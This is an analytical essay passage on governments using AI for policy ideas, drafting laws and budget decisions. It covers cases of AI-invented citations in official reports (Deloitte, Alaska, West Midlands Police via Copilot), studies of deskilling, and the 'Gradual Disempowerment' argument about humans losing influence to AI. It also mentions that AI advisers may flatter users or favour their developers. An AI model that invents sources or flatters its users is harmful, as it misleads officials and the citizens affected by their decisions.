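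Officials do this more routinely. Northern Ireland's justice department sometimes used AI at the start of policy work to generate ideas, which staff then checked and developed, according to Patsy McGlone's *AQW 44970/22-27* (2026), a written answer to a member of the Northern Ireland Assembly. In London, the Ministry of Justice uses it for "brainstorming ideas" and tells staff to check its output against other sources, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Justice* (2026). Such checks can remove bad ideas but won't add good ones that the AI left out. Weizenbaum worried similarly about who sets the question.

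Software other than chatbots can also frame a choice. In early 2025 the Treasury gave cabinet ministers an AI tool for trying out different departmental budgets before the Spending Review, which sets those budgets for several years. The Independent reported that if ministers spent too much, the screen flashed red and showed how far income tax would have to rise, although the government had ruled out raising it. The designers could instead have shown a rise in another tax, or the effect of relaxing the borrowing rules. Ministers could still choose between schools and hospitals, but the tool steered them away from spending more on both.

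### Laws with AI-written text

In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a law that ChatGPT had written. Ramiro Rosário, a councillor, had asked it for a bill to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters, and told nobody until the bill was law. ChatGPT added a 30-day deadline for the city to replace a meter, which Rosário had not thought of. Councillors kept the power to judge the deadline, since they could read it and object to it, but they did not know that ChatGPT had proposed it.

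Britain may have done something similar. Dunn, citing unnamed officials, reported in April 2026 that an Act of Parliament contained text from a language model and that officials had decided not to publicise this. How much this matters depends on what the text does, since a heading is much less important than a penalty.

The government has since confirmed that drafters use AI. In a May 2026 answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Cabinet Office* (2026), the minister Nick Thomas-Symonds said that officials most often used AI to check and criticise drafts. He added that it could also help with the drafting itself, and that a lead human drafter remained responsible. His answer makes Dunn's report more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

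Practice varies between departments. In April 2026 the Treasury said it used AI in preparing policy drafts but not to draft legislation (Parallel Parliament, *Treasury*, 2026). Northern Ireland's economy department had used it for "various stages of policy and legislative drafting" (Patsy McGlone, *AQW 45092/22-27*, 2026). The environment department in London told MPs in May that it was not using AI for drafting, though it had explored the idea (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs*, 2026).

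The United Arab Emirates has announced a more ambitious plan. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that a new government office would link the country's laws to court rulings and data on public services. AI would use this information to suggest amendments and help write new laws, and the government expected to legislate up to 70% faster. In June 2025 the prime minister announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. If the plan works as described, AI will recommend policy as well as wording, because it will help determine which laws the government considers changing. The announcements do not show how often ministers will reject its suggestions.

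### What to fund and what to cut

Dunn also reported that the Treasury used AI to analyse departments' funding bids in the Spending Review of June 2025. He concluded that foreign-made software "helps decide" how much Britain spends on schools and hospitals. Most of his interviewees asked to remain anonymous. Statements on the record support a weaker claim. In January 2025 the Treasury minister James Murray said the department was adopting a "modern, digital approach" for the review, according to Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2025). Darren Jones, the minister in charge of the review, said the department's own tool, HMT GPT, helped pull together information from across government for better decisions.

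Jones was replying to Sky News, which had asked ChatGPT ten days before the review was published to predict its contents from public documents. Newsio's *Did ChatGPT get the spending review right?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT correctly named defence and health as the biggest winners and the Foreign Office as the biggest loser, and that Jones gave it 70%. Predicting what ministers will choose is different from advising them what to choose, and a government's known priorities make much of a budget predictable.

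An AI that lists each bid's cost and claimed benefits is summarising evidence, while one that ranks the bids is making a recommendation. The ministers' statements better fit summarising but don't rule out recommending. The Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagining the Spending Review* goes further, proposing a system that departments would use to draft their bids and that would eventually advise on how strong each bid was. If the Treasury then assessed the bids with a similar model, departments might learn to write bids to suit the model.

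American officials have acted on AI recommendations more openly. In 2025 an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency wrote a program that used a language model to pick out contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. ProPublica found that the program processed only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and sometimes invented the contract's value, listing some contracts worth about $35,000 at $34 million. It marked more than 2,000 contracts for possible cancellation. The department said that staff reviewed each one before cancelling it, and ProPublica identified at least two dozen that the department cancelled. The engineer said he would never recommend that anyone simply run his code and follow its results.

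In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft federal regulations with Google's Gemini. The department's top lawyer told staff that rules didn't need to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough". Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute warned the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker that a judge can strike down a rule if an agency skips required procedures, and that errors in AI-written text are not always obvious.

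### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI avatar called Diella as minister for public procurement. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* reported his promise that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100% free of corruption". The AI itself would then have decided who won contracts worth billions.

Rama then scaled back his promises. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays reporting by the Spanish newspaper *El País*, quotes him as saying that the government was giving Diella responsibility only for processing data quickly, not for governing or for final decisions. MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, which also mentions the state's director of AI, notes that procurement would not be left to Diella alone. Opposition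 politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake. Formally, the president's decree had already made Rama responsible for creating and running Diella.

There is no public evidence that Diella has awarded a contract, and so far it has worked more as a spokesperson than as a minister. Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, an undated government notice, reports that the economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement by autumn of the following year. The notice probably dates from 2026, which would make the target autumn 2027, two years after Diella's appointment. In November 2026 Diella presented a procurement reform in a video message, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

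Meanwhile, prosecutors put the head and deputy head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest. Digi24 reports that the allegations include rigging tenders and kidnapping a businessman to make him withdraw from one. The investigation was still open at the end of Diella's first year in office, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). None of this shows that anyone tampered with the software. But whoever controls the agency can decide what data the software receives and how it scores bids, so corruption would still be possible without an official awarding the contracts.

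Diella has a minister's title but, on the available evidence, has not made any decisions. Officials chose which American humanities grants to end by following ChatGPT's labels, although ChatGPT had no formal power over the grants.

### Bans and permissions

Irish departments have some of the strictest rules. The Irish Times collected them from ministers' replies to Ged Nash, a Labour member of parliament. The finance department forbids staff to use AI to generate memos for the government, ministerial speeches or answers to parliamentary questions. The foreign affairs department bans AI-written policy documents, and the health department forbids the use of generative AI for official work without an approved case. Other departments are less strict. The transport department permits AI first drafts of some documents, and the enterprise department lets staff use AI to support decisions but tells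 them to make their own value judgements.

Most of these rules govern the wording of documents, which is easiest to police. An official who is banned from using AI to write memos can still ask a chatbot which options exist and what is wrong with each, then write the memo herself. The department for public expenditure explicitly allows AI for initial background research. The enterprise department's instruction comes closer to protecting judgement, but a manager would find it much harder to enforce.

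Tech.eu reports that Liz Kendall, Britain's technology secretary, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had not used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking up their posts in September 2025, though both used AI privately. A government spokesperson said that officials used AI tools to support the work the two ministers direct. Ministers may therefore read AI-assisted advice without using a chatbot themselves. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026) records that an MP asked whether the department had used AI to draft legislation or policy. Narayan replied that ministers had not, and said only that officials used approved AI tools across their work.

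Other rules concern security. The Treasury bans consumer chatbots for official business but gives ministers and officials HMT-GPT, which runs on Claude and ChatGPT, according to Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). The *New York Times* reported that in March 2026 the US Senate's administrators told aides they could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work such as drafting and preparing briefings. Limiting aides to approved products protects confidential data but doesn't prevent them from asking a chatbot how the senator should vote.

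The British housing ministry holds whoever writes a document "fully accountable for policy judgement and conclusions", whether or not they used AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government* (2026). This rule works only if authors check what the AI gives them, and some official reports show that people don't always do so.

### Reports that cite works nobody wrote

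In 2025 Australia's employment department published a review by Deloitte of a computer system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte charged about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of. The book did not exist, and neither did several other sources or a quotation from a judge. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded part of its fee. The department said that the recommendations had not changed. If so, either other evidence supported them or the argument had never relied on the nonexistent sources.

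In 2024 Alaska's education commissioner used AI to help draft a proposal to restrict phones in schools, and the state board voted for it while it still cited non-existent studies. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI because its reference list included invented sources. He called unchecked AI output the most plausible explanation. A 2025 education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited a film that a university style guide had made up to show students how to cite films. Its writers did not confirm that they had used AI.

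Several people had usually read these documents before publication. Reviewers mostly check whether the argument makes sense, and an invented reference doesn't affect that. Language models tend to assemble such references from realistic parts, such as a real scholar's name and a likely title, so readers won't notice them unless they know the field or look the work up. A few spot checks may miss them. If one reference in ten is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 59% chance of finding nothing wrong, and one who looks up 20 still has a 12% chance. Each reader may also assume that someone else has checked.

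In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham, England, barred supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match against Aston Villa, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The police report cited trouble at an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told MPs that the force did not use AI and blamed a web search. In January 2026 he corrected himself, saying that the invented match had come from Microsoft Copilot, and he retired within days. The committee had other evidence, so the error may not have changed its decision. The chief inspector of constabulary found that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured, which helps to explain why nobody checked whether the match had happened.

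## Whether the ability to judge fades, and what preserves it

When governments worry about machine errors, they usually make a person responsible for catching them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why that person may be unable to do so. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where automation had left operators to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong.

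Taking over an automated process requires skill, and skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has spent years only watching the process may no longer be good at running it. She also has to take over when it is already behaving strangely, which requires more skill than usual. Knowledge fades in the same way, since people recall most easily what they use often. Operators who ran a plant by hand used to arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency has no time for that.

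Watching is also hard, because even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also thought the job contained a contradiction, since an operator is poorly placed to say which of a computer's decisions are wrong if the company installed it because it makes better decisions than the operator.

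Bainbridge noted a concern that the first automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to step in. She cited research on attention and on plant operators, but did not measure how quickly anyone's skill declined.

### Endoscopists with and without AI

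The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopies, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 that the same doctors performed without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience.

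The fall is probably not due to chance, but AI may not have caused all of it. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. Total colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the result, in a comment published by Science Media Centre España (2025).

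The results from days when the AI was on also give reason for doubt. Doctors then found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without help before the system arrived, though that gap could be due to chance. The doctors may have become less careful on all days, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

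Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors' attention had lapsed but their skill might have been intact, and they might have recovered quickly once they knew they would be working without AI.

Researchers in Norway (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) have since run a longer test, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

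| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors, any adenoma | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant loss of skill in either group, and no lasting gain. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients. The study was too small to rule out a moderate decline. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error ranges from a fall of roughly five percentage points to a rise of about two.

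Both studies could be right, because AI mostly helps doctors find small adenomas and the Norwegian measure left out polyps under 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. Doctors who have used AI may therefore overlook more small growths and still find the dangerous ones, though neither study tested this.

A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), also found no decline in detection without AI. It covered 4,712 matched patients over three years at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its rooms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs further testing.

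Losing a skill may also do little harm if nobody needs it any more. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once feared that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen if complications arose. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, surgeons could treat many of those complications without opening it. Analysts may likewise no longer need some of their skills, such as building a forecast by hand. The skill of weighing lost lessons against hospital admissions will still be needed, unless ministers hand over that choice as well.

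### No direct evidence on officials

Nobody appears to have measured whether officials, policy analysts or citizens become worse at judging policy after relying on AI. Mowshowitz was already claiming in 1977 that they do, but the claim still rests on analogy.

The closest comparison comes from accounting. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a company that stopped using the software that kept its accounts of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets. According to *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), the company's accountants had relied on the software for more than a decade, and when it was gone they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) argues that workers and managers grow complacent together. Workers stop following what the system does, maintaining their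 own competence and assessing the output, and they and their managers may not notice the loss. This is a case study, so it can show how skills erode but not how often.

Experiments on the general public are larger but much shorter. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, some with a chatbot that had the answers, and then removed the chatbot without warning. In the better controlled of two such experiments, with 585 people in the final sample, those who had used the chatbot solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Chatbot users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. But people chose how to use the chatbot, so these last two groups may have differed in other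 ways.

The gap between the groups may reflect missed practice or lower motivation, since the people working alone had just practised on 11 problems and many of the others had not. Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is too short a time to make anyone forget fractions. Lenharo describes a similar result from a trial that Anthropic ran with 52 software engineers. Those who used AI for a coding task scored 50% on a quiz about it afterwards, against 67% for the rest. The AI users had failed to learn something new, rather than lost an ability they already had. In a ministry, the risk may therefore be greater for new recruits than for experienced analysts.

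The comparison with policy work is imperfect. An endoscopist learns from the laboratory whether the growth she removed was an adenoma, but a policy analyst seldom finds out whether her advice was right. She may therefore learn less from practice to begin with, but any decline in her judgement would also be harder to notice. None of these tasks required anyone to weigh one group's interests against another's, either.

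A government could test the claim directly by copying the Norwegian design. Analysts would write advice on past decisions before getting AI, while using it and after losing it, and assessors would grade the advice without knowing which stage it came from. A comparison group without AI would show how much analysts change over time anyway.

### How an institution loses a skill

A ministry can lose its ability to judge even if no individual analyst gets worse at it. Suppose 10% of its analysts leave each year and their replacements have only ever worked with AI. After seven years, fewer than half of the staff who learned to work without it remain, and after twenty years about 12% do. If the ministry also cuts junior posts, as the Social Europe essay warned, it will have fewer people to promote into senior ones.

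The ministry may then decide that it no longer needs a separate analytical team, especially if the AI is more accurate. But a less accurate team can still be valuable because it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions right, and a team working separately gets 800 right, with unrelated errors. They will disagree on 260 questions, including 80 of the 100 that the AI got wrong. If someone can settle those disagreements correctly, the mistakes fall from 100 to 20. If the team starts by asking the AI, or the ministry disbands the team, there are no disagreements to investigate and all 100 mistakes remain.

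A team of analysts is difficult to restore once it has been disbanded. In 1995 the US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions since the 1970s. Members tried repeatedly over the following decades to revive it and failed, although another congressional agency later built up a science team. A ministry that disbanded its analysts might face the same problem, and would have fewer people left who could explain what it was missing.

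### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described a broader version of this danger in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on people. A state needs its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army, so it has reasons to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, and they can withhold their labour if it does not. Those reasons weaken once AI does most of the work. People could still vote, but those with the most AI could use it to influence opinion and write the rules.

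This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI rebelling. A company that keeps people in jobs that AI does more cheaply will lose customers, and a government that restrains its companies may fall behind other countries. Kulveit and colleagues also think the changes would reinforce one another. For example, as wealth moves away from ordinary people, they also lose political influence, which makes it harder for them to vote for a correction. The researchers fear that the loss could become permanent.

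Their argument doesn't depend on people losing the ability to judge policy, because even people with excellent judgement could lose their influence if nobody needed their cooperation. But people who could no longer judge policy for themselves would be slower to notice that they were losing influence.

One reply is that institutions can go on serving people they don't need. Norway's government draws enormous revenue from oil, yet voters still remove governments they dislike, and children and pensioners receive schooling and healthcare although they produce little. Many other oil states are much less responsive to their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, so a country with strong institutions might keep them after AI takes over most work. However, Norway's government still relies on people to staff its ministries, courts and army, and Kulveit and colleagues describe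 a world in which governments would not.

Another reply is that people will have AI too. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects better forecasting and information tools to help people steer away from gradual disempowerment. This addresses the danger that nobody notices the disempowerment, but not the competitive pressure, because a government that understands where it is heading may still be afraid to slow down alone.

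### Making people answer first

The most direct way to keep people thinking is to make them do some of the work before they see the AI's answer. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) by asking 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who received the answer and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so a ministry that let staff choose their own software would probably end up with a less effective design.

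Even a small obstacle can make people consult a language model less. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions and a button that revealed a model's answer. On subjects where they had outscored the model in a short quiz, some participants saw a reminder of both scores and had to click again to see the answer. These participants looked at the model's answers less often, and their accuracy hardly changed. They also used the model less for biology, where nobody had faced the extra click, so a warning about one subject can put people off advice they need on another.

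These experiments measured reliance on AI in a single sitting, so they did not test Lange's hope that people would keep a skill over time if they weighed an AI's answer against their own reasons. The best evidence on whether skills last comes from schools. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students GPT-4 for practice in mathematics. Students who used the ordinary chatbot later did worse without it than students who had never had one, but a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

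Bainbridge proposed regular practice without the machine, either at the real controls for part of each shift or on a simulator. She added that unforeseen faults cannot be simulated, so training should teach general problem-solving. A health ministry could have its analysts work through an invented epidemic without AI, with a different disease each time. This would take a few days a year, and the ministry could see from the results whether its staff were getting worse.

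### Duties to give reasons

American law requires agencies to give reasons for their decisions, and courts can strike down a decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence. In The Regulatory Review's *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese asks whether the Environmental Protection Agency could lower its limit for ozone because ChatGPT had recommended it. When he asked, ChatGPT readily recommended lowering the limit from 70 parts per billion to 60. Coglianese argues that a court would reject a rule with no other basis. The agency would have to review the health evidence, compare alternative limits and explain its choice.

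He thinks the law allows an agency to use an AI system if it can show that the system performs a repeated task better than people do. Deliberately refusing to use the system would then almost certainly be unlawful. But the agency sets only one national standard for each pollutant, so it can't prove the quality of ChatGPT's advice by counting how often it has been right. When agencies can't check an AI's record, the law would require them to do their own analysis.

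However, a court reads the reasons without seeing who wrote them. An AI that can recommend 60 parts per billion can also draft a comparison of 55, 60 and 65, and officials may sign it without having thought about any of those options. The duty therefore ensures that a written justification exists, but not that any official could have written it. Questioning the official in person, as Buchanan's test requires, would reveal more. Courts also enforce the duty only after someone sues, and the duty varies between countries. English law, for example, imposes no general duty on public bodies to give reasons.

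### Citizens' assemblies, vTaiwan and the Habermas Machine

Citizens' assemblies give members of the public practice in making policy judgements. In 2016 and 2017, 99 randomly selected Irish citizens spent five weekends on the country's abortion law. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, discussed the evidence in small groups and voted. In that vote, 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason, at least in early pregnancy, and in a 2018 referendum 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. The members relied on experts for medical and legal facts but weighed the arguments themselves.

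An assembly can't keep a whole electorate practised at judging policy. If Ireland held a new one of the same size every year, a voter would have about a one in 650 chance of serving over fifty years. But an assembly can give a minister an independent answer to compare with advice from officials or an AI, as long as its members don't get their views from the same AI.

Software can involve more people. In 2014, volunteers and officials in Taiwan set up vTaiwan to discuss new laws. The following year, they used an online tool called Polis to consult the public about Uber. Participants wrote short statements and voted on one another's, but could not reply to them, so they had little opportunity to quarrel. The software grouped people who voted alike and highlighted statements that appealed to several groups. Participants broadly agreed on requirements such as insurance for passengers, and the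 government drew on these for its new rules. By 2018, vTaiwan had considered 26 issues, and by a commonly cited count about 80% of them had led to government action. But the government did not have to follow the results, and use of the platform later declined.

In Polis, people write the statements and a program sorts them. The Habermas Machine also writes the statements. Google DeepMind researchers named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafts several statements for the group, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system picks the one with the best combined ranking. Members then criticise that statement, and the system revises it.

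The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, including 200 in a virtual citizens' assembly. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The human mediators were fellow participants, so a professional might have done better. The researchers also found that the revised statements gave weight to minority objections.

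This is closer to an AI that helps people understand issues, which many people in CIP's survey wanted, than to one that decides. Participants form an opinion before they see the machine's text, and they can reject what it writes. But agreement doesn't show that a group has judged well. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a shared mistake may end up with a well-written statement that repeats it. The study also didn't test whether participants became better at deliberating without the machine. People who always have a machine find the compromise might get less practice at finding one themselves.

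### The case for AI advisers

Some writers expect AI to improve human judgement. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, expects this if people trust their AI advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods to find out what is true, and different advisers share enough common ground to trust one another's reasoning. His main concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever more capable successors. He argues that if this would be dangerous, good advisers would tell everyone so. People and governments would know that others were hearing the same advice, which would make it easier to agree to stop. He rejects building advisers to promote a particular policy because nobody would have reason to trust them.

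Forethought describes more everyday tools that would flag misleading claims, show how often a source had been right before, or help officials examine their own values before a decision. It argues that good tools make it easier to recognise other good tools, so early improvements could lead to further ones. It thinks bad tools could have the opposite effect, and warns that people who outsource their thinking may lose the ability to think critically.

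Goldhaber raises objections himself, including flattery, bias towards the developers' interests, and the gradual disempowerment of human decision-makers. He also concedes that it may be too hard to confirm that an adviser's suggestions are wise. That is the main gap in his case, because his second condition requires people's trust to be well placed, and no adviser has a track record on intelligence explosions.

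The advisers' supporters would also have to show that good advice improves people's judgement. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much better models are now available, but the doctors in that trial were not held back by gaps in the model's knowledge. They would have scored higher by following it more closely, which is an argument for deference. To show that judgement had improved, researchers would have to find that people with advisers became better at telling good advice from bad, or did better on new problems once the adviser was gone.

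In *Dangers of deference* (2022), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who has worked on reducing the risks of advanced AI, gives reasons to doubt that even excellent advice would be enough. He was writing about people who defer to other people, and he accepts that deferring often makes sense. But someone who adopts a conclusion by deferring doesn't get the reasoning behind it, so she can't apply it well or revise it when the facts change. A minister who knew in March 2020 only that experts favoured closing schools could not have worked out what to do in July, when the evidence about children had changed. Benson-Tilsen adds that people who expect to defer have less reason to look for information, and that a group of them will count the same evidence several times and make the same mistakes.

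A minister with an AI adviser could at least ask it again in July, and a good adviser would revise its advice. That answers the objection about changing facts, provided she knows that something has changed. It doesn't answer the objection about shared mistakes, where Goldhaber's and Benson-Tilsen's positions conflict. Goldhaber wants advisers to have a common foundation so that people can coordinate, but a flaw in that foundation would mislead everyone at once. Advisers could share standards for showing their evidence and still come from different developers and use different data. People could then trace a disagreement to its source, though they would give up some of the easy consensus that Goldhaber's plan depends on.

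In *The problem of graceful deference*, Benson-Tilsen proposes that people say openly when they are deferring, because nobody can become an expert on everything. He wishes that, when asked in 2016 why he worked on decision theory, he had said it was mainly because Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, was working on it. He considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject, but believes that deferring to him led the field to put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build dangerous AI. If more people had admitted that they were deferring, critics could have challenged Yudkowsky's argument instead of an apparent consensus.

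Officials could do the same in their advice to ministers, by noting beside a figure that it came from an AI and that nobody in the department had checked it. A minister who saw that note beside four of five estimates would know that those four might amount to a single opinion. Nobody has tested whether such notes would change decisions, and experiments with labels have had mixed results, so it would be unwise to expect too much. But the notes would take little time to write, and an official writing one would have to consider whether she had checked the figure.
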